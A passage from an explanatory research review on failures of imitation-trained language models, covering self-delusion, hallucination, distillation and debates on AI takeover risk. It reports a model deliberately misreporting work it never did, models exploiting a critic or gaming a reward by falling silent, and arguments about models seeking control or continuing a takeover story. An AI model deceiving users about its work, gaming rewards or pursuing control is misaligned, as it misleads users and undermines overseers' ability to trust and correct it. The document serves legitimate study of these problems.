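Some false reports may be deliberate. Halstead and Westover document requests that o3-mini couldn't carry out, such as executing a long algorithm by hand. Its reasoning often showed an intention to deceive the user about having done the work. A model that deliberately misreports its work isn't deluded about it. Readers usually can't distinguish deception from delusion by the final answer alone, so invented actions are weaker evidence of self-delusion than they first appear.

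### Do we need self-delusion to explain hallucination?

There are simpler explanations for why a model makes a false statement in the first place. Leo Gao argues in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that imitating better-informed people teaches a model to write as confidently as they do without knowing what they know. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about fine-tuning in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. If the example answers contain facts that the model doesn't know, training on them teaches it to state things it doesn't know. If they say "I don't know" about facts that it does know, it learns to withhold them. The people writing the examples can't easily tell which facts the model knows.

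An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in 2024 supports Schulman's view. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it got worse at answering questions about facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* links hallucination to how developers grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of its answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Most of the influential tests don't penalize wrong answers, so developers who train for high scores produce models that guess.

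Both explanations are probably right about the first false statement, and they account for far more hallucinations than self-delusion does. Most questions get a short answer, which leaves little room for one false statement to lead to others.

They don't explain why GPT-4 gave a factor that it rejected in a new conversation. The earlier "no" must have influenced what came next. Self-delusion explains this influence, but so does a learned habit of giving a reason for every answer. A good test would insert a randomly chosen answer to a question the model is undecided about, then check whether this changes its predictions about other facts that depend on the right answer. A habit of justification would change only the reasons the model gives. Chen and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to this test because the experimenters chose the claim, but the models could check it with simple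 arithmetic.

### Does a mistake point to a careless writer?

A model can also use its own text as evidence about the writer. In Sinha and colleagues' running sums, wrong answers led to more wrong answers. This self-conditioning has two possible explanations. The model may predict badly after a long list of wrong sums because such a list is unlike most of its training text. Or it may be predicting well, since people who have made many mistakes usually make more, and a good predictor of their text should predict further mistakes.

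For example, suppose that 90% of writers are careful and get 1% of sums wrong, while the other 10% are careless and get 30% wrong. A model that can't tell which kind it is imitating should begin with an error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. The first ten answers then change the picture:

| First ten answers | Probability that the writer is careless | Expected error rate on the next sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
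| All correct | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Three wrong | 99.6% | 29.9% |

A perfect imitator of these writers would therefore show strong self-conditioning. If it made the three mistakes itself, by chance, this would also be self-delusion, with the writer's carefulness as the hidden variable. The mistakes would not be evidence of how careful a writer is, because no writer made them. They might be evidence that the model is unreliable at sums, but that is no reason for it to choose a wrong answer to the next one.

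The two explanations make different predictions about scale. If self-conditioning comes from poor fit, it should shrink as models get larger and train on more text. If it comes from the model inferring what kind of writer it is imitating, it should persist or even grow, because a better predictor needs fewer clues to identify the writer. The largest models Sinha and colleagues tested still showed self-conditioning, although they had no trouble with the task or the length of the context.

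This favors the inferred-writer explanation. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* also supports it, reporting that the correctness of the whole earlier text mattered more than that of the last ten items. A writer's carelessness lasts, so under this explanation older mistakes should count as well as recent ones.

Neither result shows which explanation is right. Sinha and colleagues tested only post-trained models, which no longer simply predict what people would write, and a list of wrong sums in an artificial format may be unfamiliar to a model of any size. Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, but both explanations allow this, because a model that recalculates each sum doesn't need to predict what the writer would do. Repeating the experiment on base models of several sizes would be more informative. The inferred-writer explanation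 also predicts that the effect should shrink if the text attributes the mistakes to someone else.

High confidence in errors doesn't reliably disappear in larger models either. In Xu and colleagues' study, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 got 39.8% of trivia questions wrong, and the 72-billion-parameter version got 24.7% wrong. The share of these errors that counted as delusions rose from 32% to 42% when confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers, but fell from 78% to 30% when the models stated their confidence in words. Larger models therefore seem to be better at expressing doubt but more consistent in their wrong answers.

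### Personality drift in long conversations

The same kind of inference could change a chatbot's personality. Suppose a cheerful assistant happens to give a slightly gloomy reply. If the model treats this reply as evidence about the character it is playing, its next reply will be a little gloomier, which is further evidence of a gloomy character.

Chatbots' personalities can drift during a conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation after it insulted users and declared its love for a reporter in long conversations. Li and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 by giving chatbots a character to play and having them talk to each other. The chatbots followed their instructions noticeably less well within eight rounds.

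Li and colleagues instead argue that the model attends less to the instructions at the start as a conversation gets longer, so it can lose the character without learning anything from its own replies. The user's messages can also move the model away from the character. In 2026, Lu and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tracked how far several models' internal states moved from those typical of a helpful assistant. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code, but drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message strongly predicted where the model's internal state ended up.

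The user's influence and the fading effect of the instructions may therefore explain most of the drift. Researchers could test how much the model's own replies add by rewriting them in a different tone while keeping the user's messages and the length the same, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong sums. They would also need a human comparison, because people's moods also change over a long conversation, and a model that imitated people well would reproduce those changes.

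## Does training a model on its own output remove these failures?

A recording shows what followed from the demonstrator's actions, but not what would have followed from the imitator's. ALVINN's original recordings contained no drifting van. In the brake-light example, the light is almost always on when a pedestrian is present and off otherwise. In the game with the prize and the frog, every recorded player knew where the prize was. When the imitator acts for itself, it encounters the missing or rare cases: the van drifts, a pedestrian appears while the brake light is off, and the model opens a box and finds a frog.

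To remove these failures, an imitator has to act and then learn what it should have done, or at least what its action led to. The value of training a model on its own output therefore depends on where the correction comes from.

### Asking someone who knows

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy for self-delusion that they call counterfactual teaching. It requires an expert who knows the hidden variable θ and is available during training. For the five-armed slot machine, it would work like this:

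1. The software picks the best arm at random and tells the expert, but not the model.
2. The model gives a probability for each arm that the expert might pull next.
3. The model draws an arm from these probabilities and pulls it. This pull goes into the history.
4. The expert names the arm they would have pulled. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that arm, and the software then discards the expert's answer.
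5. The model predicts whether the machine will pay out, sees the result, and returns to step 2.

The model loses nothing for pulling the wrong arm, only for giving the expert's choice too low a probability.

The method works because the pulls in the history give no information about θ. The probability of a history is the product of P(θ), the model's probabilities for its own pulls, and the machine's probabilities for the payouts. The model has no access to θ, so its probabilities for its own pulls are the same for every θ and cancel out. This leaves P(θ) times the payout probabilities, which is the intervention formula.

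Suppose the first pull was arm 3 and it gave no reward. In recordings of the expert, arm 3 is the best in 33% of such cases, so the expert pulls it again 27% of the time. In the model's own runs, arm 3 is the best in only 8% of such cases, and the expert would pull it again 14% of the time. Training on the expert's answers in the model's own runs therefore teaches the model the correct rate, 14%.

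The procedure looks almost the same as DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger prepares a learner for situations that the recordings don't cover, so a learner that could already predict the expert perfectly would gain little from it. Ortega and colleagues point out that when a variable is hidden, even that learner needs the expert's answers.

Fixed recordings can't replace the expert, because a recording that starts with the same arm the model chose may come from a machine with a different best arm. For a medical report, counterfactual teaching would require a doctor who has seen the scan to suggest the next word after every word the model writes.

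### A padlock that stays shut

Douglas and colleagues show that the expert is unnecessary if the world responds to the model's actions. Their stock-trading model predicts a profit from every trade because the trader in its training data always made one. When the model trades without the trader's information, half of its trades lose money. Retraining it on these real results lowers its predicted chance of a profit to 50%.

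One test of the idea used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the padlock opens when all of them match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code. A small transformer trained on their games could learn the first ten digits but not the last five. It also learned that the padlock opens when an expert has finished flipping switches, and it predicted the same after its own flips, which it made without knowing the full code.

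Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labeled the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and retrained it on the results. They measured delusion as the divergence between the model's probability that the padlock will open and the correct probability, and this fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The retrained model found the code 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% before. A model trained only on random play found it 0.05% of the time, so the expert recordings were still useful for learning how the game works.

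Retraining made the model much better at predicting its own success but hardly made it more successful. Someone who plays in the experts' style without knowing the code flips each of the five switches once, and so passes through at most 6 of the 32 possible combinations, or 19%. Both versions of the model did about as well as that. A better strategy would be to keep trying new combinations, which the experts never had to do.

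In a smaller version of the game, the model's prediction loss was higher after retraining than after pretraining. The results of uninformed attempts are harder to predict than those of expert attempts, so the higher loss isn't a sign of failure.

### Why a model may avoid the best first move

A model can also choose an action as if a less able agent, rather than the model itself, would take the later steps. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

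In one example game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the other two are. If the first card is a diamond and either of the others is a heart, the player loses. The best first card is therefore a diamond, as long as the player follows it with two more.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. After a first heart they win with probability ½, and after a first diamond with probability ¼, since they still have to choose two more diamonds by chance. To make the model play well, its user asks it to continue a game that the player wins. By Bayes' rule, it starts with a diamond with probability

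P(diamond | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

This is a perfect prediction about the random players who won. But the model avoids the best first card, a diamond, because the random players usually wasted it. If the model did start with a diamond, it would choose two more, because all the winners who started that way did.

Retraining on its own winning games solves the problem. In those games the model never wastes a first diamond, so each round doubles the odds of choosing one:

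| Player | Probability that the first card is a diamond | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this works in general for tasks with a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and actions, and a single success or failure at the end. Let G(π) be the policy that results from conditioning policy π on success. They define the incoherence of π as

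κ(π) = Σₛ KL(G(π)(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)),

which adds up, over all situations s, how much conditioning on success changes the policy's choices. If the first policy gives every action some probability in every situation, applying G again and again leads to an optimal policy, and the incoherence shrinks to zero. The reason is that each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The last step improves first, which makes good earlier steps more likely to succeed in the next round.

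The theorem assumes that each retraining is exact. With a limited number of games, a good first move that the model makes once in a million games may never appear in the data.

In a test on tic-tac-toe, a small transformer first learned from all 255,168 possible games. It then played against an opponent that moved at random, and Douglas and colleagues retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and the figures are averages over four repetitions:

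| | Score, playing first | Score, playing second | Incoherence, playing first | Incoherence, playing second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, but the incoherence fell and then rose again, ending slightly higher than it began for the first player. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence that the model played better because it had become more coherent. The result is still consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence will disappear in the limit.

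Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may be one reason language models need carefully worded prompts, but they didn't test any language models. For example, a model asked for a correct proof might avoid an elegant approach because most people who try it get lost halfway.

### Rewarding whole answers

Developers train language models on their own output mainly through reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In the simplest version, developers keep the correct answers and train the model on them as examples. This is the operation G in Douglas and colleagues' theorem.

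Training a model on its own output supplies much of what recordings lack. If the model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the correction along with the answer. If it builds on a false statement it wrote, the answer is usually wrong, so training doesn't reinforce the error. Reinforcement learning may also explain why self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking, but so could the removal of earlier reasoning from the context.

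The reward is a single number for an answer of hundreds or thousands of tokens, so it gives little information about which step was wrong. *One Symptom, Three Levers* adds that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on reasoning the base model already produces. This fits the theorem's condition that the first policy must give every action some probability, because a model can't learn from a successful answer it never produces.

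#### A model of the stock market

A reward can also measure how closely a rollout resembles the recordings. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Li and colleagues (2026) used such a reward on a model that had learned to predict the messages traders send to an exchange about Google's stock. The model writes 500 messages in a row, and a simulated exchange carries them out. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish the results from real messages. The training software makes small random changes to the model and moves it toward the changes that the critic scores higher.

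Before this training, the model's divergence from real messages was 3.1 times as large at the end of the 500 messages as at the beginning. After it, the figure was 2.3 times, and the model accumulated 26% less excess divergence (95% confidence interval 20% to 33%). Continuing the original model's ordinary pretraining with the same amount of computation made no clear difference. The improvement took fewer than 50 million tokens of training, compared with 48 billion in pretraining.

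This is good evidence that feedback on rollouts can reduce compounding error where more recordings can't. The loss on real messages rose by about 0.1%, so better prediction of them doesn't explain the improvement. Although error grew more slowly, the total divergence at the end fell by only 11%. A different training algorithm slowed the growth even more, but its divergence started much higher and ended about where the original model's did.

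The model also learned to exploit the critic. Realism improved for the first 15 to 20 training steps and then got worse. By step 50, one of three runs was 25% less realistic than the original model. Bismuth and colleagues therefore chose which version to keep based on statistics that the critic didn't influence.

### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation gives feedback on each token. A small model, the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. This resembles DAgger with the teacher as the demonstrator. According to *Pass the Baton* (2026), on-policy distillation is now standard in post-training.

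A weakness of this method is that the teacher has to continue text it would not have written. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They found that the teacher's predictions on the student's text differed more from its predictions on its own text as the text got longer. The teacher also gave the student's tokens a lower probability than the student did, but this is weak evidence that the teacher misjudged them, because a good teacher should give bad tokens a low probability.

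Tests of whether the teacher can finish the student's work are more convincing. In *O²PD* (2026), a teacher solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone, and its student solved 73.8%. When the teacher had to continue the student's solutions, its accuracy fell as the student's part got longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked drop in accuracy when the student's attempt was heading for a wrong answer. The teacher could reject the attempt and start again, so the drop shows that it often fails to. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness when they gave reasoning models wrong solutions to check.

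*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes how, after a mistake, the teacher's probabilities split between tokens that continue the error and tokens that correct it, and the student learns from both. If the student is stuck in a repetition loop, the teacher also predicts more repetition, so their predictions match and the student learns nothing.

#### Closer to the teacher, further from the answer

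*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a student on problems that it usually or often failed. The student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's throughout training, but its accuracy fell in all eight configurations counted. The same software improved a weaker student from 43.6% to 48.2% accuracy on easier problems.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The main test had only 30 problems, and three training runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 percentage points. The successful comparison also used a different student, so it doesn't show that problem difficulty caused the different outcome. Yang and colleagues think the teacher reinforced the student's early errors, which would make the method least effective when the student needs a lot of correction.

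As a proposed solution, *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct answers from beginnings that the student wrote, then uses that teacher to train the student.

### Training on corrected mistakes

Wang and colleagues instead avoid having the teacher continue text that already contains errors. As the student writes, their software compares the probability the teacher assigns to each step with a limit, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain. When a step falls below the limit, the software returns to just before the point where the probability dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from there. The training example consists of the student's flawed steps, a word such as "However", and then the teacher's continuation.

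Such examples serve the same purpose for text as Pomerleau's shifted images did for the van. Pomerleau could calculate the right steering for a van that had drifted, but here a stronger model supplies the correction.

A student with 4 billion parameters averaged 66.6% on three mathematics tests after this training, compared with 52.8% after ordinary imitation of the teacher's solutions and 59.4% after the best competing method. With a different teacher, the lead over the best competing method was smaller (77.6% to 75.1%).

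On one contest, the full method raised single-attempt accuracy from 21.3% to 34.2%. When Wang and colleagues left the flawed steps out of the examples, accuracy still rose to 32.1%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than seeing mistakes and their corrections, perhaps from having the teacher continue good beginnings that the student had written.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

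On-policy self-distillation is the closest practical method to counterfactual teaching. The informed expert is a copy of the student that is given the solution.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what an ideal student would learn from such a teacher. If z is everything the student can see and r is what only the teacher can see, the student's best distribution is

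p(· | z) = the average of the teacher's distributions q(· | z, r) over all r that are possible given z.

For example, suppose half of the cases that look the same to the student have a fracture. The informed teacher writes "fracture" for those cases and "no fracture" for the others, so the student should give each a probability of ½. These probabilities are correct, but the student still can't distinguish the two kinds of case, and no amount of training on the same input can make it as accurate as the teacher.

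*PAST* (2026) contains an extreme example. A student flips a fair coin ten times and succeeds if all the results are the same. The teacher knows in advance what the student's last flip will be and always recommends that side. Anyone who followed its advice would succeed every time. But given the flips so far, the recommendation is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the student learns to keep flipping a fair coin and still succeeds only 0.2% of the time.

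The student has a better chance on mathematics problems, because the problem determines the solution and a more capable student could work it out. Hossain and colleagues cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter model's attempts partway through and had both the student and the informed copy finish them. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, the informed copy reached the right one 77% of the time and the student 37%. When the original attempt had ended correctly, the informed copy was right 99% of the time and the student 95%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the informed copy's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 percentage points to 17.

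About 70% of the training text for these two models came from attempts that never reached a correct answer. Self-distillation raised scores by an average of 3.1 points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2.0 for the one with 4 billion and only 0.1 for the one with 8 billion. When Hossain and colleagues trained almost entirely on attempts with a correct final answer, the largest model gained about 3.2 points, but this required generating many more attempts.

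A model can learn an overconfident tone from its teacher even when the teacher's average over solutions is correct. A teacher given the solution doesn't need to write "wait, let me check that", whichever solution it is given, so averaging over solutions doesn't restore the hesitation. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty, and warns that this may lead to the model giving wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

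### Feedback or mere reuse?

All of these methods add information from outside the student. Training a model on its own output without any such information doesn't correct it.

Suppose the model in the prize game writes complete records by itself, including what was in the box. Every record contains a prize, as the experts' records did, so after retraining on them the model still predicts a prize with 100% probability. If someone instead opens the boxes and records what is there, half of the records contain a frog, and retraining lowers the predicted chance of a prize to 50%. The padlock experiment likewise worked because the game, not the model, determined whether the padlock had opened.

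Ortega and colleagues argued in 2021 that if a language model's output on the web becomes part of the next training set, learning from it will only confirm the model's delusions. The model's own distribution is already the best fit to an unlimited sample of its output, so ideal retraining on that sample would change nothing. A limited sample will miss some rare outputs by chance, and the retrained model may no longer produce them.

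Machine-written text on the web carries some human feedback, because people select and edit much of what they publish and a reader may reply that a statement is wrong. This feedback is strongest for errors that readers can notice. Readers will probably complain about a program that doesn't run, but they may not complain about a plausible account of a meeting that never took place.

Feedback removes self-delusion only if the hidden fact is also independent of the model's choice. Douglas and colleagues assume in their proof that the environment draws the hidden fact at random and that the model then acts without knowing it. If someone set the padlock's code to match whatever the model had tried, the model would learn that its guesses are always right.

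### When the checker doesn't know either

A reward can reflect only what the grader knows. If two situations look the same to both the model and the grader, a given answer earns the same reward in both, even if it is true in one and false in the other. A grader who hasn't seen a patient's scan can reward a report for being clear and plausible, but can't check whether it is true. If graders also prefer a definite finding to "I would need to see the scan", training will make invented findings more common.

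The market model had a problem of this kind. Its critic received the stream of messages but not the resulting list of open orders. Most measures of realism improved, but the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which depends on that list, became 34% less realistic.

The checker sometimes lacks a fact that is easy to obtain. For example, a grader who reads only the final answer can't tell whether a model ran its code, but could find out from the software's log of tool calls.

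An informed checker can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, if wrong answers lose points and "I don't know" doesn't. But this training doesn't supply the missing fact. The model in the restaurant would learn from customers' reactions that its guesses about the menu are often wrong, but it would need to see the menu to answer reliably.

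## Do these failures weaken the case that models trained on human text will behave like people?

Most of the failures that researchers have measured in language models are failures to carry out a task, such as looping, making a false claim or recovering badly from a mistake. An agent that repeats a failed search, for example, is still trying to do what its user asked. What a very capable model would aim for is a separate question. Some researchers expect it to have human-like aims, because pretraining fits the model to human behavior.

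### Why imitation might lead to human-like aims

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defended this kind of optimism in the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, arguing that AI, "even superhuman AI, will remain much more controllable than humans". Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, and explains why he is much more pessimistic.

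Pessimists point to evolution, which favored reproduction yet produced people who invented birth control. Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that selection acts on genes, while animals do most of their learning within a single lifetime. Evolution therefore shaped what people want only indirectly, whereas pretraining adjusts the network itself to make human-written text more probable. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope adds that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution couldn't select against wanting it, but developers can train a model not to do things they dislike.

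*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes the narrower claim that a system that only imitates humans probably won't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of any human, and training discourages poor imitation.

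Nate Soares accepts part of this in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He expects that an AI will easily predict what people want, but will care about something that matches what they want only in familiar conditions. Similarly, people understood reproduction well when they invented birth control, but they wanted other things. Pope has argued that human values are easy to learn, so a model should acquire them before it becomes dangerous. Soares answered that Pope's examples show that a model can judge what is moral, not that it cares about acting morally.

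A model that fails in competence pursues a human-like aim badly. A model whose aims have changed works, perhaps very well, toward something its demonstrators didn't want. The main objections to the optimistic view differ in which of these problems they predict and how much they depend on the failures of imitation learning.

### Could an imitator become a better planner than its demonstrators?

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger argued in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should also learn something like the planning behind them. It probably won't learn exactly the same process. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. Such a model could seek resources and control because they help with almost any long-term goal.

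Cohen and Hutter question whether a model could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. The two are easy to tell apart, because no human has ever started a plan by taking over the world just to make sure the plan succeeds. A predictor also has to fit all its data, and it would be cumbersome to explain that data as human planning in most contexts and optimal planning in a few.

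A rough calculation supports this reply. Suppose that one document in a thousand contains a choice that shows a person's limited planning, and that a model with unlimited planning gives that choice half the probability it should. Each such document adds one bit to the model's loss, so a billion documents add a million bits. An ideal learner that weighs simplicity against fit would favor the unlimited planner only if describing the human limits took more than a million bits.

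The calculation covers only choices that people have written about. For new situations, a reader commenting on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggested training a second network to tell the imitator from the human. The reader expected this network to detect any attempt by the imitator to seize control of its laboratory. Krueger doubted that developers would have a good enough detector in time, and argued that a preference for simple explanations favors a planning process over a table of memorized responses.

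Krueger's objection is closest to causal confusion, because the model fits the recordings with a wrong account of what produced the actions. It doesn't depend on compounding errors or self-delusion. But the consequence would be a change in the model's aims, not just a driving error such as failing to brake. Hidden variables, if anything, weaken the objection. Krueger notes that people may decide using context the model lacks, in which case the solution it learns may look very different from human planning.

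### Does more text cure causal confusion?

In 2022, Robert Kirk and Krueger argued that training ever larger models on fixed data might leave them causally confused. In their example, people tend to wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, but the model can't observe the weather. Someone in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time on sunny days and 25% of the time on other days. In a place where half the days when people wear shorts are sunny, someone in shorts buys ice cream 57.5% of the time. Where nine in ten are sunny, the figure is 83.5%. A model trained on data from more places learns an average that may be wrong for each of them. If the model were used to sell ice cream, persuading people to wear shorts wouldn't help, because it is the sun that leads them to buy it.

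Kirk and Krueger thought this was more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than to stop them from becoming highly competent. They also warned that a model confused about its own goal could competently pursue the wrong thing.

Text often includes clues about the missing variable, since a post about ice cream may mention the beach or the month. People also often write about causes, so a model can learn both that people tend to wear shorts when they buy ice cream and that the shorts don't cause them to buy it. It needs both facts to predict what people write. None of this helps if the text contains no evidence of the missing variable.

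#### Learning to experiment from recordings

The best experimental reply comes from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a transformer by behavioral cloning on recordings of an expert manipulating five variables, A to E, which affected one another differently in each episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and chose the best variable to change.

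In the training recordings, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The learner ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. The learner had copied a method for finding causes that also worked on causal links absent from its training data.

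Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model. In a text game, one of three features (color, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the player could experiment to find out which. Four examples in the prompt covered only two of the features. Chinchilla could still identify the third, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

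These results show that a model can learn more than correlations from a fixed record if the record includes experiments and their results. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, data from an experiment are still experimental data when someone else reads them in a scientific paper.

But their expert with the five variables began each episode without knowing the answer, and the record included everything it learned. The expert in the game with the prize and the frog already knew the answer, and the record didn't show how it knew. A debugging log resembles the five-variable recordings, while an encyclopedia article or a medical report is more like the prize game. Pretraining on text like debugging logs should therefore teach models to investigate, and pretraining on text like articles and reports should teach them to assert things without investigating. Lampinen and colleagues agree that confounding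 remains a problem for passive learners, and expect training on a model's own actions to give more robust results.

The ice-cream example is a failure of competence, because the model's goal is still to sell ice cream but its method is useless. Causal confusion would affect the model's goals only if something that accompanies the intended goal replaced it. Sam Marks describes such a case in the discussion of Byrnes's post. If a "thumbs-up" button and a happy user always go together in training, the model could end up with either one as its goal.

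Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small version of this test. In the recordings, the rewarded object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so the expert's choices didn't show which feature mattered. Learners that also had to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and the same held for color and texture. This is encouraging for models trained on human text, in which people often explain what they want and why. The explanations in the experiment were always reliable, though, unlike people's stated motives.

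### Is predicting a writer the same as being like one?

In the 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "imitation" is the wrong word because predicting text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict them. Similarly, a scientist reports the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model has to predict the result from the description of the method.

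Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a person well enough to predict their mistakes and act them out on stage without being equally prone to them. He would therefore be surprised if a model trained on such a different and harder task ended up thinking as people do.

The comparison shows that imitation doesn't have to limit a model to human ability, but it is weaker evidence about how a trained model thinks. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that it establishes only that the training task is prediction, which leaves open whether the resulting model is an imitator. Scott Alexander similarly argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a person is a predictor of the next sensation at the same level that a language model is a next-token predictor, so the label doesn't distinguish them.

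Yudkowsky also argues that a model able to simulate human planning contains a planner that might pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner only computes a plan. If a model simulates someone planning to manufacture computers, no computers get made unless something sends the emails and pays the bills. An agent with tools can do both, but it would be taking the actions it predicts the person would take, not following the planner's own plan.

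Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on any of the three failures, since it would apply even to a perfect predictor. Like an actress, a predictor behaves as its character would for as long as it stays in the role. The failures matter when it has to work out which character it is playing. Unlike a person, it has to infer this from what it has just written, and self-delusion can lead it to the wrong character.

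Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument of this form from a 2022 work by the writer Gwern Branwen. In it, a model comes to treat its recent output as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by trying to take over the world. Branwen thought this was plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. It is the clearest example of self-delusion changing a model's aims.

Cohen and Hutter offer two replies. The first is that training gives the model little basis for favoring this explanation of its text, because people wrote the text it learned from. The second is that a human author couldn't write a takeover plan that works in the real world, so an imitation of that author couldn't either. The first reply is less convincing for a chatbot, whose instructions usually state that it is an AI. The second implies a limit on the harm, but an imitation of a hostile character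 could still do as much damage as a hostile person.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that discussion of AI in pretraining data can be self-fulfilling, making models behave in more or less aligned ways. This bears on the same worry as self-delusion, but here imitation has succeeded, and the model's dispositions change because it has learned from what people wrote about AI.

### What if the situation is new?

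When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they often penalize it for moving too far from its pretrained version, which imitates human text. The penalty is meant to keep the model from doing things people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why it can fail in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. Sampling from the imitator will almost never produce the action. A reward-trained model that always takes it receives a penalty of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, for diverging from the imitator. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real person instead.

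Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator can't avoid leaving such openings. For every theory of how the demonstrator behaves, another makes the same predictions until some new event, then predicts that the demonstrator will do whatever earns the most reward. If the event has never happened, no recording counts against the second theory. Its only disadvantage is that it takes longer to describe. If its description is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the original theory's weight, however many recordings there are. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and it does so extraordinarily slowly.

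To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained a model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, a base model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator that the teacher had to stay close to. The reward was higher when the student's replies had a more positive tone, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. When the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 20 per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. With a limit of 10, the teacher said nothing part of the time.

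A limit of 10 allows behavior to which the imitator gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than those of the teacher model with a limit of 20 in 89% of comparisons. Staying silent used up little of the limit because, once silence had begun, Mixtral readily predicted more of it, the same tendency that keeps a repetition loop going.

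The theorem describes an idealized learner that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Part of their argument also requires that the highest-reward behavior is generally simple, and the experiment doesn't show this.

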